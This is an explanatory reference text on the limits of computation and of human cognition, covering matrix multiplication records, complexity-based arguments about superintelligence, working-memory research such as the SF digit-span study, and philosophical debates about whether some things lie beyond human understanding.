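Afshani and colleagues reached the same bound for electronic circuits, assuming that an unproved conjecture about networks is true. They considered only shifts, such as moving every digit two places to multiply a decimal number by 100. A circuit that can shift a number by any amount must be able to carry each of the n digits to many different places. If each component has only a few wires, most pairs of components are about log n wires apart. Moving n digits that far takes about n log n wires, unless the circuit can save some by mixing digits together on the way and separating them later. The conjecture implies that it cannot, so even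 shifting would take about n log n wires, which Afshani and colleagues found surprising.

The answer also depends on what counts as a step. Gashkov and Sergeev point out that Kolmogorov's n² is correct for circuits made of square cells on a flat surface, where the wires also take up room. Such circuits are more restricted than the machine Kolmogorov had in mind. On an idealised computer that handles numbers of log n digits in a single step, multiplication takes only about n steps. Larkin and Simon counted a solver's operations as part of the representation for a similar reason.

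### Forty-nine multiplications

Strassen also set a record for multiplying matrices that lasted from 1969 to 2025. A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers, and multiplying two matrices means combining each row of the first with each column of the second. For two 2 × 2 matrices this normally takes eight multiplications, but Strassen did it with seven. A 4 × 4 matrix can be treated as a 2 × 2 matrix whose entries are 2 × 2 blocks, so using his method on the blocks and again inside them takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. Mathematicians have proved that seven is the minimum for 2 × 2 matrices, but 49 was only the best anyone had found for 4 × 4 matrices.

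In May 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) announced that AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to write and improve programs, had found a method with 48 multiplications. It works for complex numbers, which include roots of negative numbers like those Bombelli used. The models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores the results, and the system builds on the programs that score well. In this case the program was itself a search procedure, and the successful version came after 15 rounds of changes. The white paper *AlphaEvolve* reports improvements to 14 matrix multiplication methods in all. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that the researchers also tested the system on more than 50 open problems in analysis, combinatorics, number theory and geometry.

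An earlier DeepMind system had already reached 47 multiplications, but only in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. For ordinary numbers, Shmuel Winograd had a method that used 48 in the 1960s. It relies on a × b being equal to b × a, which is not generally true of matrices, so his method, unlike AlphaEvolve's, cannot be applied to blocks of a larger matrix the way Strassen's is.

Within weeks, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4×4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, showed that the complex numbers were unnecessary. Rewriting the matrices in other coordinates changes the numbers a method uses but not how many multiplications it takes, and they found coordinates in which every number is an ordinary fraction. They did the same for another of AlphaEvolve's records, a method for multiplying a 3 × 4 matrix by a 4 × 7 one with 63 multiplications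 instead of 66. They mention in a footnote that someone had already announced a similar result with 48 multiplications.

The new method saves only one multiplication in 49, about 2 per cent, which lowers the exponent for large matrices from 2.807 to 2.792. Theorists have had methods with exponents below 2.4 since about 1990, though these are faster only for enormous matrices. Including additions, the best version that Dumas and colleagues give takes about 7 × n^2.792 operations, while a similarly tuned version of Strassen's method takes about 5 × n^2.807, so the new method takes fewer operations only when the matrices have several billion rows.

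Still, many able people had tried for more than half a century to beat 49, which nobody can say of long multiplication before 1960. A record that has survived serious attempts to beat it is better evidence of a limit than an untested one, even though 49 was eventually beaten.

### Does complexity cap every mind?

Some writers argue that no intelligence, human or artificial, could get very far ahead of what exists now, because the number of steps needed to solve some problems grows so quickly with their size. Their standard example is the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a number of cities. Ten cities allow 181,440 trips, and twenty allow about 61 quadrillion. Some exact methods are faster than trying every trip, but the worst cases still become unmanageable for every known exact method as the number of cities grows. Most computer scientists think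 this is true of every possible exact method, but nobody has proved it. It is an unproved conjecture, as Kolmogorov's was in 1960, although far more people have tried to refute it.

The essayist Gwern Branwen sets out the argument in *Complexity no Bar to AI* before attacking it. In outline:

1. Most tasks that matter to an intelligent agent are hard in this way.
2. Agents can solve such tasks only when they are small.
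3. So the best agent can solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals.
4. Solving slightly larger tasks brings only slightly larger rewards.
5. Slightly larger rewards make little difference in the long run.
6. So artificial systems that outperform humans would make little difference either.

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, applies this reasoning to the design of intelligence. If the difficulty grows with the square of the intelligence sought, a machine twice as capable as the team that built it can design a machine only about 1.4 times (the square root of 2) as capable as the team, which is 70 per cent of its own level. Gwern objects that the machine could copy itself and get 100 per cent. He also thinks Naam's models level off because they hold computing power fixed, when a capable system could obtain more.

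His reply to the first step is better. Results about hard problems usually concern methods that are exact and work on every case, including the worst, and people seldom need either. By 2007 researchers had a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world that was within 0.0474 per cent of the shortest possible. They have also solved an instance with 85,900 cities exactly, because the cases that turn up in practice are often far easier than the worst ones. People can also change the problem, for example by putting barcodes on the floor for a warehouse robot that is bad at finding its way. Similarly, Abel ruled out a formula for fifth-degree equations, but Newton's method still gives the answer.

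But approximation does not always help. A key that is almost right does not open an encrypted message, and cryptographers choose problems whose typical cases seem to be hard. Gwern notes that spies instead steal keys or tamper with the computers, which gets them the message without making the mathematical problem any easier. For some problems, even good approximations are hard to find. In one such problem, each condition involves three yes-or-no choices and fails for only one combination of answers. Random choices satisfy seven eighths of the conditions on average, and Johan Håstad proved in 1997 that, if the computer scientists' conjecture is right, no fast method can guarantee more.

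Gwern also replies that complexity theory ignores constant factors, so two agents can face the same growth in steps and still differ enormously in speed. How much this matters depends on the growth. Suppose one agent can handle problems of size 50, and another can take a million times as many steps:

| Steps for a problem of size n | Largest size for the faster agent |
|---|---|
| n | 50,000,000 |
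| n² | 50,000 |
| 2ⁿ | about 70 |

The third step of the argument holds in the last row, because a million times the computing power adds only about 20 to the size of problem that can be solved. More hardware helps little with problems like that, and a cleverer agent would have to approximate, stick to easier cases or solve a different problem.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Gwern quotes, observes that such limits would plausibly apply to brains as much as to computers. They limit what any agent can do, but do not show how close humans already are to that limit. Gwern's example of the world tour suggests that people with computers are very close on some tasks, since no intelligence could shorten that tour by more than 0.0474 per cent. Gwern answers that small margins can still decide who wins. A shipping company that removes the last 1 or 2 per cent of waste from its routes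 gains a lot if its profit is only a few per cent of its revenue. This is a good argument about competition between companies, but the advantage then depends on how close the rivals are, which complexity theory does not measure.

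## Measuring what the unaided mind can hold, 1956–2025

Since the late 19th century, psychologists have been measuring how much one person can keep in mind while working without paper. Complexity theory cannot show this because it gives limits for minds in general. Psychologists have found some fairly consistent limits, and a few people who exceeded them by a factor of ten.

### Seven items, or four

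The psychologist George Miller brought together several kinds of measurement in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956). Many came from experiments based on Claude Shannon's theory of information. One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely possibilities. Choosing among four takes two bits, and choosing among eight takes three. In a typical experiment, a listener hears one of several tones and says which it was. People hardly ever make mistakes with two or three tones, but they start to confuse them as more are added. The answers never carry more than about 2.5 bits, however many tones there are, which is equivalent to telling about six tones apart without error. *Form and Function in Information for Visual Perception* also gives 2.5 bits as the average over many such studies.

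Miller also discussed memory span, the longest list that a person can repeat in order after seeing or hearing it once. For most adults it is about seven items. People can repeat about nine binary digits (9 bits), about seven decimal digits (23 bits) and about five words drawn from a list of a thousand (50 bits). Miller concluded that memory holds a roughly fixed number of *chunks* rather than bits. A chunk is anything the person already knows as a unit.

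One of George Miller's examples was a change of numerals. The psychologist Sidney Smith practised reading binary digits in groups and giving each group a new name. In groups of three, 110 101 001 011 100 111 becomes 6 5 1 3 4 7 in base eight, which reduces eighteen digits, twice the usual span, to six. With codes like this, Smith learned to repeat about 40 binary digits.

In 2001 Nelson Cowan argued that even seven is too high for the underlying store, because people recall more than it holds by silently rehearsing a list and grouping the digits as they would a telephone number. When experimenters prevent this, most adults hold three to five chunks. In one such test, coloured squares appear for a quarter of a second, too briefly for the viewer to name the colours. The screen goes blank for a second, then the squares return with one marked, and the viewer says whether its colour has changed.

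Suppose the viewer holds K of the N squares. The marked square is then in memory on K/N of the trials, and on the rest the viewer guesses. Guesses of "changed" are equally common whether or not the colour changed, so subtracting the false alarms from the correct detections removes them:

K = N × (share of changes detected − share of false alarms)

If a viewer shown eight squares detects 70 per cent of the changes and reports a change on 20 per cent of the trials without one, the estimated number of squares held in memory is 8 × (0.7 − 0.2), or four. This formula assumes that memory has separate slots. Some researchers think instead that people divide a limited amount of precision among all the items, so each extra square makes memory of the others less precise.

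### Four variables in one judgement

Relating items to one another is harder than holding them in mind. Graeme Halford and colleagues (2005), in *How Many Variables Can Humans Process?*, tested this with bar charts of statistical interactions, where the effect of one thing depends on another. If a cough medicine beats sugar water by more in children than in adults, that is a two-way interaction. If this difference between children and adults is larger in winter than in summer, the interaction is three-way. If the seasonal contrast is in turn larger in cities than in villages, the interaction is four-way, and many readers will find it hard to follow.

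Halford and colleagues tested people who were used to reading charts of interactions between variables. The participants were slower and less accurate with four-way interactions than with three-way ones, and they did no better than chance with a five-way interaction. The researchers concluded that four variables is about the most that people can relate in one step.

People can get round this limit by combining variables. Speed combines distance and time, so someone thinking about speed has only one variable to handle, but they have to separate it again to see what changing the distance alone would do. Working on paper removes most of the difficulty. A chart of a five-way interaction with two values per variable has 32 bars. Adding the heights of sixteen bars and subtracting the other sixteen, according to a fixed rule, gives the size and direction of the interaction. A patient schoolchild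 could do this arithmetic, even though the experts could not work out the interaction by looking at the chart.

### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, measured speed instead of storage. They estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits a second in tasks as different as typing and memorising cards. For each task, they calculated the number of bits needed to pick out the correct outcome from all the possible ones, then divided by the time taken. The final version appeared in *Neuron* in January 2025.

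A fast typist copies 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. A letter picked at random from 26 would carry 4.7 bits, but English is so predictable that each character adds only about one bit, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits a second. Hitting a key harder or blinking does not count, because it does not change the text. Typists slow down sharply when copying random letters, so finger speed probably does not limit them.

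| Task | What the person gets right | Bits | Seconds | Bits a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 1,467 digits | 1,467 | 300 | 4.9 |
| Typing English | ten characters | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfold | one of 43 quintillion arrangements | 65 | 5.5 | 11.8 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack | the order of 52 cards | 226 | 12.74 | 17.7 |

The digits, the cube and the cards are feats by record holders. Zheng and Meister's full list runs from about 5 to 50 bits a second, with reading at 28 to 45 and speech at 39, so "about 10" is a round figure for a tenfold range. Some of the spread comes from differences in how people count the bits. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) cites about 39 bits a second for speech when counted by sounds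 and an estimate of about 13 when counted by words. In *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016) varied how uncertain a display was and how long people saw it, and estimated only 3 to 4 bits a second for the control of attention.

Zheng and Meister answer several objections. People who seem to have photographic memories do not win memory contests. An artist who draws a city after a helicopter flight has taken in less than it appears. If he placed a thousand buildings correctly, each in one of a thousand styles, he would have absorbed about 10,000 bits in 45 minutes, or 4 bits a second. A 1970 report conflicts with their figure. It describes a woman who could mentally combine two patterns of 10,000 random dots seen on different days, which implies nearly 100 bits a second. Zheng and Meister doubt it because no later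 reports have supported it.

The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate left out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that counting them would make the rate vastly higher. For conscious tasks, he called the argument "pretty airtight".

The evidence for a constant rate is weaker. In 1952 the psychologist William Hick found that reaction time grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of choices, so each doubling of the choices adds the same delay. *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking* describes this as a constant rate of information gain. But in an experiment by Mowbray and Rhoades (1959), one person responded as quickly to four alternatives as to two after practising for tens of thousands of trials. Practice can therefore change the rate, at least on a simple task.

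The measure also counts only output. A chess player who thinks for twenty minutes and then picks one of thirty legal moves has produced about 5 bits. The limit of ten bits a second applies to how fast people can choose among outcomes, not to how much each choice achieves, which can be a great deal if the person is choosing between two good plans.

### From 7 digits to 79

In the best-known case of someone breaking a measured limit, a student at Carnegie Mellon University raised his digit span from 7 to 79 in more than 230 hours of practice, as Ericsson, Chase and Faloon (1980) report in *Acquisition of a Memory Skill*. The student was Steve Faloon, the paper's third author. In *Skilled Memory*, Chase and Ericsson (1980) call him SF and say he had average memory and intelligence for a college student.

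An experimenter read SF random digits, one a second, and he repeated them in order. After a correct answer the next list was one digit longer, and after a mistake it was one digit shorter. On the fourth day SF said he had reached his limit. On the fifth day his span jumped, and he reported for the first time that he was turning digits into running times.

SF was a good long-distance runner and knew many running times. He stored 3492 as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, near the world record for the mile. Some groups could not be times. For example, 896 would mean 8 minutes 96 seconds, so he stored it as a man aged 89.6. He stored 1943 as a date near the end of the Second World War. After about 100 sessions he was coding 95 per cent of the digits, roughly two thirds of them as times and a quarter as ages.

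With the codes alone, he could have remembered about 28 digits, or seven groups of four. To remember more, he needed a way to keep the groups in order, which Chase and Ericsson call a retrieval structure. He arranged the groups into larger groups and used each group's place to recall it. Numerals become shorter than tallies in much the same way, by grouping the groups.

SF was storing most of the digits in long-term memory. Ordinary people remember almost none of the digits after an hour of such tests, but by the end of training he could recall more than 90 per cent of them. When the experimenters gave him lists he could not turn into running times, his span fell almost to its starting level.

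That is also why the practice did not improve SF's memory for letters. His span for random consonants was still about seven, because he knew thousands of running times but had no comparable stock of meanings for strings such as RKDF. He could presumably have built one if he had known a few thousand abbreviations.

Ericsson, Chase and Faloon conclude that, with an appropriate mnemonic system, there is "seemingly no limit to memory performance with practice". One student, SF, is weak evidence for that, though Norris, Hall and Gathercole (2019), in *Can short-term memory be trained?*, report that a second runner also made large gains after being taught the same method. SF took in one random decimal digit a second, which is 3.3 bits a second, well below Zheng and Meister's limit of 10 bits a second.

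### An abacus in the head

Some users of the Japanese abacus learn to calculate without the device, by picturing its beads. Each column has one bead worth five and four beads worth one, so five beads are enough for any digit. To add 72 to a pictured 56:

1. The tens column shows 5, and 7 more will not fit. Push up a bead in the hundreds column and take 3 from the tens, because 7 is 10 minus 3. The tens column now shows 2.
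2. The ones column shows 6. Push up two more beads to make 8.
3. Read off 128.

People who calculate on an imagined abacus often flick their fingers in the air as they work. They have to recall only which beads to move, not that 5 and 7 make 12.

A mental abacus showing 9,999 uses twenty beads, but people can hold only about four things in view. Michael Frank and David Barner (2012), in *Representing Exact Number Visually Using Mental Abacus*, tested trained children in India to find out how they manage this. The results suggest that the children stored each column as one unit with its own internal structure. Their limit was about three or four columns, close to Cowan's figure. They lost relatively little accuracy when they had to handle speech while calculating, less than people doing ordinary mental arithmetic, so they were probably not reciting number words to themselves.

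Children who choose mental abacus classes may be unusual to begin with. Barner and colleagues (2016) therefore ran a three-year randomised trial in India with 204 children, aged five to seven at the start. Those who learned mental abacus did better at arithmetic than the control group, but their working memory did not improve. Children who started with better spatial working memory gained more from the lessons. Earlier claims that abacus training enlarges working memory may have come partly from comparing children who already differed.

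In 2017, Barner and colleagues published a one-year trial of mental abacus instruction in an American school, which found no significant advantage in calculation over ordinary lessons. The method apparently takes more than a year to improve calculation, and some children may never benefit much from it.

### Number words and unfamiliar bases

Most people learn only the ordinary numerals and the number words of their own language, and these also affect how easily they calculate. Göbel, Inglis and Bahnmueller (2025) review the experiments in *The cognitive processing of numerical bases*. English-speaking and Mandarin-speaking children count equally well up to ten. Beyond ten the Mandarin speakers do better, especially above twelve, where their number words are "ten three", "ten four" and so on. Korean children learn earlier than English-speaking children to take three tens and two ones when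 asked for 32 objects from a supply laid out in tens. The English-speaking children mostly count out single objects.

To separate the effect of number words from that of schooling, one study compared children who all spoke Chinese at home and shared a school system, but some learned to count in Chinese and others in English. The language they learned to count in affected how they counted backwards and did on a test of number skills, but not how they counted forwards or understood place value.

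Word order has a more specific effect. The German for 24 is *vierundzwanzig*, "four-and-twenty". In languages with this order, up to half of children's mistakes in writing numbers are reversals, such as 42 for 24. Norway changed its number words to match the order of the digits in 1951, after the telegraph agency noticed that callers made fewer errors that way. Many older Norwegians still use the old words.

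The base affects adults too. Basque counts in twenties, so 35 is "twenty fifteen", and Basque speakers were faster than Spanish speakers at sums that match this pattern, such as 20 + 15. Neth and Payne (2025), in *Decade effects in mental addition*, found that people add a list more easily if it contains pairs that make a round number, such as 7 and 3, and that they reorder sums to use them. Those pairs are easy only because the notation is base ten; in base eight, 5 and 3 would make a round number instead.

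Working in an unfamiliar base can be hard even for computer science students. In one study that Göbel and colleagues describe, about 700 of them took a test on bases other than ten. The hexadecimal (base 16) number 2A means two sixteens and ten, or 42, but about 15 per cent of the students consistently treated places as if they kept their base-ten values. About a quarter answered as though a number written in a larger base was always larger.

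Yet adults do well with invented base-3 numerals made of new symbols. In one experiment, people saw only the first twelve numerals in order, then picked the larger of two. They were right 81 per cent of the time with numerals they had seen and 76 per cent with the next twelve, which they had to work out for themselves. That task was easier because it required no calculation, but Göbel and colleagues also suspect that familiar digits get in the way, because the students had to suppress what they already knew about them.

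In their review, Göbel and colleagues also cite Schlimm and Neth's step counts for Roman numerals, but say they know of no experiment on how such differences between numeral systems affect people.

### Rising and falling IQ scores

Average scores on intelligence tests rose a great deal over the past century, which would be unexpected if human minds had already been close to their limit. In 1987 James Flynn, a political scientist in New Zealand, documented the rise in 14 countries. Pietschnig and Voracek (2015) combined studies from 31 countries and estimated the rise at nearly 3 points a decade from 1909 to 2013. Over a century that is almost two standard deviations, so an average person of 1910 would score not much above 70 by modern standards.

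Flynn argued that schooling and modern work taught people to sort things into abstract classes and to reason about hypothetical cases. He did not think that people in 1910 were close to intellectually disabled. When a test question asks what dogs and rabbits have in common, the answer that earns points is that both are mammals, but someone in 1910 might have said that you use dogs to hunt rabbits. If Flynn is right, much of the gain came from a new way of representing problems, and the old scores were a poor guide to what those people could have learned.

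Memory span seems to have risen little, if at all, as IQ scores rose. Gilles Gignac (2015) found no increase in adults' forward or backward digit spans in 85 years of data. Wongupparaj and colleagues (2017) did find small gains when people repeat a list forwards, but losses when they repeat it backwards.

In several countries the scores have since levelled off or fallen. Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2018) studied the test scores of Norwegian conscripts born between 1962 and 1991. Scores rose for men born up to about 1975 and fell for those born later. The same rise and fall appeared between brothers, so it cannot be due to immigration or to some families having more children than others. In the United States, Dworak and colleagues (2023) found that scores on verbal reasoning and on number and letter series fell between 2006 and 2018, while those on mentally rotating shapes rose.

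If a population had reached its ceiling, its scores should level off, not decline or move in opposite directions for different skills. The Norwegian fall looks more like the result of a change in schooling, habits or attitudes to the test, though Bratsberg and Rogeberg could not say which. Average scores have therefore not revealed a ceiling. Nor have they shown that one is far away, because an average can rise by 30 points if ordinary people catch up with the best, even if the best do not improve.

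### How far training carries over

SF's skill worked only on digits, and expert memory is typically this narrow. Chase and Ericsson note that a chess master can reproduce nearly all of a 32-piece position after seeing it for five seconds, while a novice places three or four pieces. The master loses most of that advantage when the pieces are arranged at random. Experts in mental calculation have digit spans two or three times as long as normal. Hatano and Osawa tested Japanese abacus experts in the 1980s and found that their spans for letters and the names of fruit were only ordinary.

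Ericsson and Charness (1994), in *Expert Performance*, write that skills of this kind "circumvent basic limits on working memory capacity". Chase and Ericsson say instead that working memory itself grows with skill, since experts can fetch what they need from long-term memory almost as fast as if it were already in mind. Both descriptions predict much the same thing, that an expert's memory is large for familiar material and ordinary for everything else.

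Many training programmes are designed to increase memory capacity in order to improve reasoning in general. According to Norris and colleagues, more than a decade of research has shown reliable gains on tasks very similar to the trained ones, but little gain in reasoning, learning or the control of attention. Their explanation is that people who train on an unfamiliar memory task develop a routine for it, which helps only on tasks that it fits.

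Some evidence suggests that the store can grow a little. In one study that Norris and colleagues cite, people who practised detecting changes in coloured squares for 60 days went from holding 2.1 squares to 3.0. *Dual n-back working memory training evinces superior transfer effects* reports better digit spans after two kinds of memory training and no significant change in an untrained group. But people also improve when they take a test a second time. In *Is the Link from Working Memory to Analogy Causal?*, digit span rose from 8.11 to 8.61 in the trained group and from 7.72 to 8.07 in the control group, which had no training. The trained group gained about a seventh of a digit more than the control group and did not get better at analogies.

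Nobody in these studies has come close to doubling the number of separate chunks a person can hold, and practice has made people faster mainly at particular tasks. But SF increased his digit span elevenfold by changing what each chunk contained. A measured limit of four or seven chunks therefore does not determine how many digits, chess pieces or steps of a proof a person can hold, because that also depends on what the person has learned to treat as one chunk. People must repeat that learning for each new subject, and SF took more than 200 hours to learn to remember digits.

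## Whether some things are beyond human understanding, 1975–2022

Steve Faloon remembered more than seven digits because he knew thousands of running times and could turn digits into them. Some philosophers think people could never master certain subjects by recoding them in this way, because the human mind cannot form the concepts those subjects require. This would be a limit in principle for humans but not necessarily for other minds, whereas the limit Turing proved applies to every computer.

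### Problems and mysteries

In *Reflections on Language* (1975), the linguist Noam Chomsky divided open questions into problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, and mysteries, which they are not. Chomsky (2014), in *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, calls the existence of mysteries a truism for anyone who accepts modern biology. His argument runs roughly like this:

1. Humans are organisms, and like all organisms they develop according to a genetic endowment.
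2. An endowment that makes some abilities possible rules out others. What enables people to grow arms and legs prevents them from growing wings.
3. The same goes for mental abilities.
4. So there are things that humans cannot understand.

Chomsky's example is a maze whose solution is to turn right at every prime number. Rats can learn complicated mazes, but they will never learn that one, because they have no concept of a prime. He repeats the example in *Noam Chomsky and Andrea Moro on the Limits of Our Comprehension*, a conversation between the two linguists, and asks why people should be any different: "are we some kind of angels?" He suggests that voluntary action may be a mystery for humans. Neuroscientists know a good deal about how the brain moves a finger, but he thinks they have made no progress on how a person decides to lift it.

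In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), the philosopher Jerry Fodor claimed more generally that any mind, evolved or not, has a built-in structure that determines which thoughts it can have, so there are bound to be "thoughts that we are unequipped to think". Boudry, Vlerick and Edis quote this passage in *The end of science?* (2020) and report that Fodor dismissed the idea of an unbounded mind as "just incoherent".

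Hardly anyone denies that people have some cognitive limits, but Chomsky's four steps do not show that any true explanation lies outside them. People cannot grow wings, but they fly in aeroplanes, and Chomsky himself allows that they can sometimes use instruments to match how ants and bees navigate.

Turing's universal machine is a counterexample to Fodor's version. It has a fixed structure and cannot solve some problems, but no other computer can solve them either. So a mind could have a structure, and limits that no other mind could exceed.

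The maze is also a weaker analogy than it seems. Suppose the junctions are numbered from 1. A rat might learn by rote to turn right at 2, 3, 5 and 7, but it would have no idea what to do at 11. A child who has never heard of primes would be just as lost. But someone can give the child pebbles and explain that a number above 1 is prime if that many pebbles cannot be arranged in two or more equal rows of at least two. Twelve pebbles make three rows of four, but eleven cannot be arranged this way. Although 91 looks prime, the child would eventually find seven rows of thirteen and turn left at that junction.

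Nobody has found an explanation that helps a rat as the pebbles help the child. A defender of mysteries can say that people may be in the rat's position on some other subject, where nothing would help them. But the child and the rat make the same mistake at junction 11, so a present failure does not show whether a mind cannot form a concept or has not yet learned it.

### McGinn on consciousness

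The philosopher Colin McGinn, in *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?* (1989), proposed a specific case. He calls a mind *cognitively closed* to a property or a theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot extend to a grasp of it. Monkeys are closed to the property of being an electron, and armadillos to elementary arithmetic. Humans, he argues, are closed to whatever it is about the brain that makes it conscious:

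1. Some natural property of the brain explains consciousness. Call it P.
2. People cannot find P by introspection, which shows them their experiences but not how these depend on the brain.
3. They cannot find it by looking at the brain either. The senses show things laid out in space, and no spatial property seems able to explain an experience.
4. Nor can they infer it from what they see. To explain physical observations, scientists need only physical concepts, and these will never include P.
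5. So P is out of human reach.

McGinn thinks that P is not miraculous and that the science describing it would be as ordinary as the science of how the liver produces bile, but that humans could not understand that science.

He thinks greater intelligence would not help. Descendants with much larger frontal lobes would still fail if they formed their concepts of the world from perception and introspection. He leaves open whether a very different mind could succeed, perhaps one that thought about brains the way people think about numbers. If he is right, a smarter-than-human system would do better than people on this question only if it formed concepts in another way.

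Step 4 is the most doubtful. Scientists can start from more than physical observations. They can record what people say they are experiencing and what their brains are doing at the same time, then look for a concept that explains why the two match. McGinn also accepts that mathematical concepts do not seem to come from perception or introspection. People already have those concepts, and he gives little reason why they could not use them to build a concept of P.

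### From numerals to people

The Oxford physicist David Deutsch reached the opposite conclusion in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), a book that Chomsky names as a recent example of the view he rejects. Drawing on the history of numerals, Deutsch thinks that when people gradually improve a system for some limited purpose, one more small change can suddenly let it cover everything in its field, which he calls a jump to universality. Additive numerals run out of signs, while a few positional digits are enough for every whole number. Deutsch finds it puzzling that Archimedes stopped at a fixed number, since his method of naming larger and larger units could have gone on forever.

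Computers are another of his examples. Babbage's first machine, the Difference Engine, could calculate only certain kinds of table. The Analytical Engine, which he designed later and never built, would have been universal.

The numerals are a less tidy example than the computers. Even a tally can reach any whole number, given enough time, so grouping and place value mostly changed how much work it takes to get there. The same difference, between what a system can reach in principle and what it can reach at a bearable cost, causes trouble for the rest of Deutsch's argument. It goes roughly like this:

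1. A universal computer can carry out any computation that any other computer can.
2. Brains are physical objects, and a universal computer can simulate any physical object as accurately as anyone likes.
3. So whatever happens in a cleverer mind is a computation, and a person could carry it out too, given enough time and paper.
4. If the cleverer mind only has more speed or memory, people can make up the difference with tools.
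5. People can also create explanations, and there is no kind of explanation that they are unable to create.
6. So no mind could understand anything that people cannot.

Deutsch calls people *universal explainers* because of step 5. An artificial system that could create new explanations would also be a universal explainer, and he would count it as a person. It might think faster than a human, but it would not differ in kind.

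Turing's work supports step 1. Step 2 is a conjecture about physics that many physicists accept. Step 5 does not follow from the others. Deutsch wrote that nobody knew how people create explanations, and he thought this was why nobody had programmed a computer to do it. Turing could prove things about his machine, but nobody can prove that the human ability to create explanations has no limits without an account of how it works.

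Deutsch defends step 5 with a dilemma. If people lack only speed or memory, computers can supply it, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. If they lack something no tool could supply, then there is a part of the world that people could never explain, and he thinks believing in such a part is no better than believing in the supernatural.

McGinn answers that a fact can have a natural explanation that one kind of mind can follow and another cannot. Arithmetic is beyond armadillos, for example, but nobody concludes that it is supernatural. Deutsch would say that people, unlike armadillos, are universal explainers, but that is the point in dispute.

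### Simulating a smarter program by hand

An imaginary case can test step 3 of Deutsch's argument. Suppose a program understands some disease better than any doctor. Clara, a mathematician with plenty of patience but no medical training, has a printout of the program's instructions and decides to carry them out with a pencil.

Clara could not finish in her lifetime. If the program is a language model with a trillion adjustable numbers, it needs about two trillion arithmetic operations to produce each word. At one operation a second, her first word would take about 63,000 years. Printed at 500 to a page, the model's numbers would fill nearly seven million 300-page books.

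A universal machine has unlimited memory and time, which no person has. One can reply that no computer has them either, and that "universal" always describes what a system could do if it had as much of both as it needed. Clara can also use a computer instead of a pencil and have her answer in a few seconds.

But then it is unclear what Clara has understood. Even if she lived long enough to do the arithmetic, she would be multiplying and adding numbers without knowing what any of them meant. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle described a man in a room who answers questions in Chinese by following rules for manipulating the characters. The man does not understand Chinese, however good his answers are. Many of Searle's critics replied that the whole system of man, rules and notes understands Chinese. Even if they are right, this does not help Deutsch. He claims that people can understand whatever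 a cleverer mind can, and Clara would be a counterexample if the system understood the disease and she did not.

A better reply is that Clara can study what she is doing. The three-line table for Turing's machine earlier in this reference changes 1011 into 1100. Someone who followed it without any explanation would at first only be swapping signs. After trying it on 1, 10, 11 and 100, they might notice that it always produces the next number in binary, and they would then understand the procedure as well as its designer did. Clara could look for similar patterns in the printout. She could also ask the program to explain itself, and chess grandmasters have learned some new ideas from a machine that plays better than they do.

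Whether this would work for the disease depends on the explanation. Halford's participants could not interpret a chart of a five-way interaction by eye, although a schoolchild can calculate the size of the interaction. Suppose the shortest correct account of the disease involves ten thousand facts, each of which matters only in combination with most of the others. Clara could check every line on paper, but she could not combine the facts into larger chunks, as Faloon did with digits, because no group of them would make sense on its own. She would know that the account was correct but would not understand why the disease behaves as it does.

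Some mathematical truths are out of reach because, in any standard formal system, some short theorems have only enormously long proofs. If a rule could give, for any statement, a limit on the length of its shortest proof, someone could settle whether the statement is provable by trying every possible proof up to that length. Turing and Church showed that no mechanical method can settle this for all statements, so no such rule exists. Whatever formula is used to set the limit, the shortest proofs of some theorems will exceed it.

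Some of these proofs are too long for a person to read in a lifetime. A mind that differed from a human one only in being a million times faster could read more of them, and so could know things by proof that no human working alone ever would. Adding an axiom can sometimes make a very long proof short, much as a new notation shortens a calculation, but every system extended this way still has theorems with enormously long proofs. On this evidence, Deutsch may be right that minds do not differ in kind, but the remaining differences could still matter a great deal.

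### What a mind can do with tools and colleagues

Philosophers on both sides of this dispute use the word "understand" in more than one sense. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, distinguish having a true theory of something from feeling that one grasps the theory. People can have either without the other. Ptolemy's astronomy, with the Earth at the centre, is easy enough to grasp but false. Quantum mechanics makes extremely accurate predictions, yet physicists complain that it makes no sense to them.

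Boudry and colleagues give a simpler example, the tesseract, which is the four-dimensional version of a cube. Hardly anyone can picture one, but anyone can count its corners and edges using coordinates. Each corner of a square can be written as two coordinates, each 0 or 1, so a square has 2 × 2 = 4 corners. A cube's corners have three coordinates and a tesseract's have four, so a cube has 8 corners and a tesseract has 16. Two corners share an edge if they differ in exactly one coordinate, so three edges meet at each corner of a cube and four at each corner of a tesseract. Each edge has two ends, so the cube has 8 × 3 / 2 = 12 edges and the tesseract has 16 × 4 / 2 = 32.

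Vlerick and Boudry accuse McGinn of mixing up the two senses. He concludes that people can never find the true theory of consciousness, but his evidence is that thinking about it bewilders them. This is fair criticism of step 3 of his argument, which relies on what people can imagine finding convincing. It does not fully answer step 4, which is about the concepts scientists could introduce, whether or not they found them satisfying.

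Chomsky's favourite historical case, Newton's theory of gravity, shows why the two senses matter. The theory described the motions of the planets, but it had the Sun pulling on them across empty space, which Newton himself called an absurdity. Chomsky concludes that scientists gave up on an intelligible world and settled for intelligible theories about it. Boudry and his colleagues are more optimistic about such episodes, because ideas that once seemed absurd, such as a moving Earth, now bother nobody. It is hard to say whether later physicists understood gravity better or had just stopped worrying, but they did make progress on the absurdity itself. In Einstein's theory of 1915, a mass bends the space and time around it, and changes spread outwards no faster than light, so nothing has to act at a distance.

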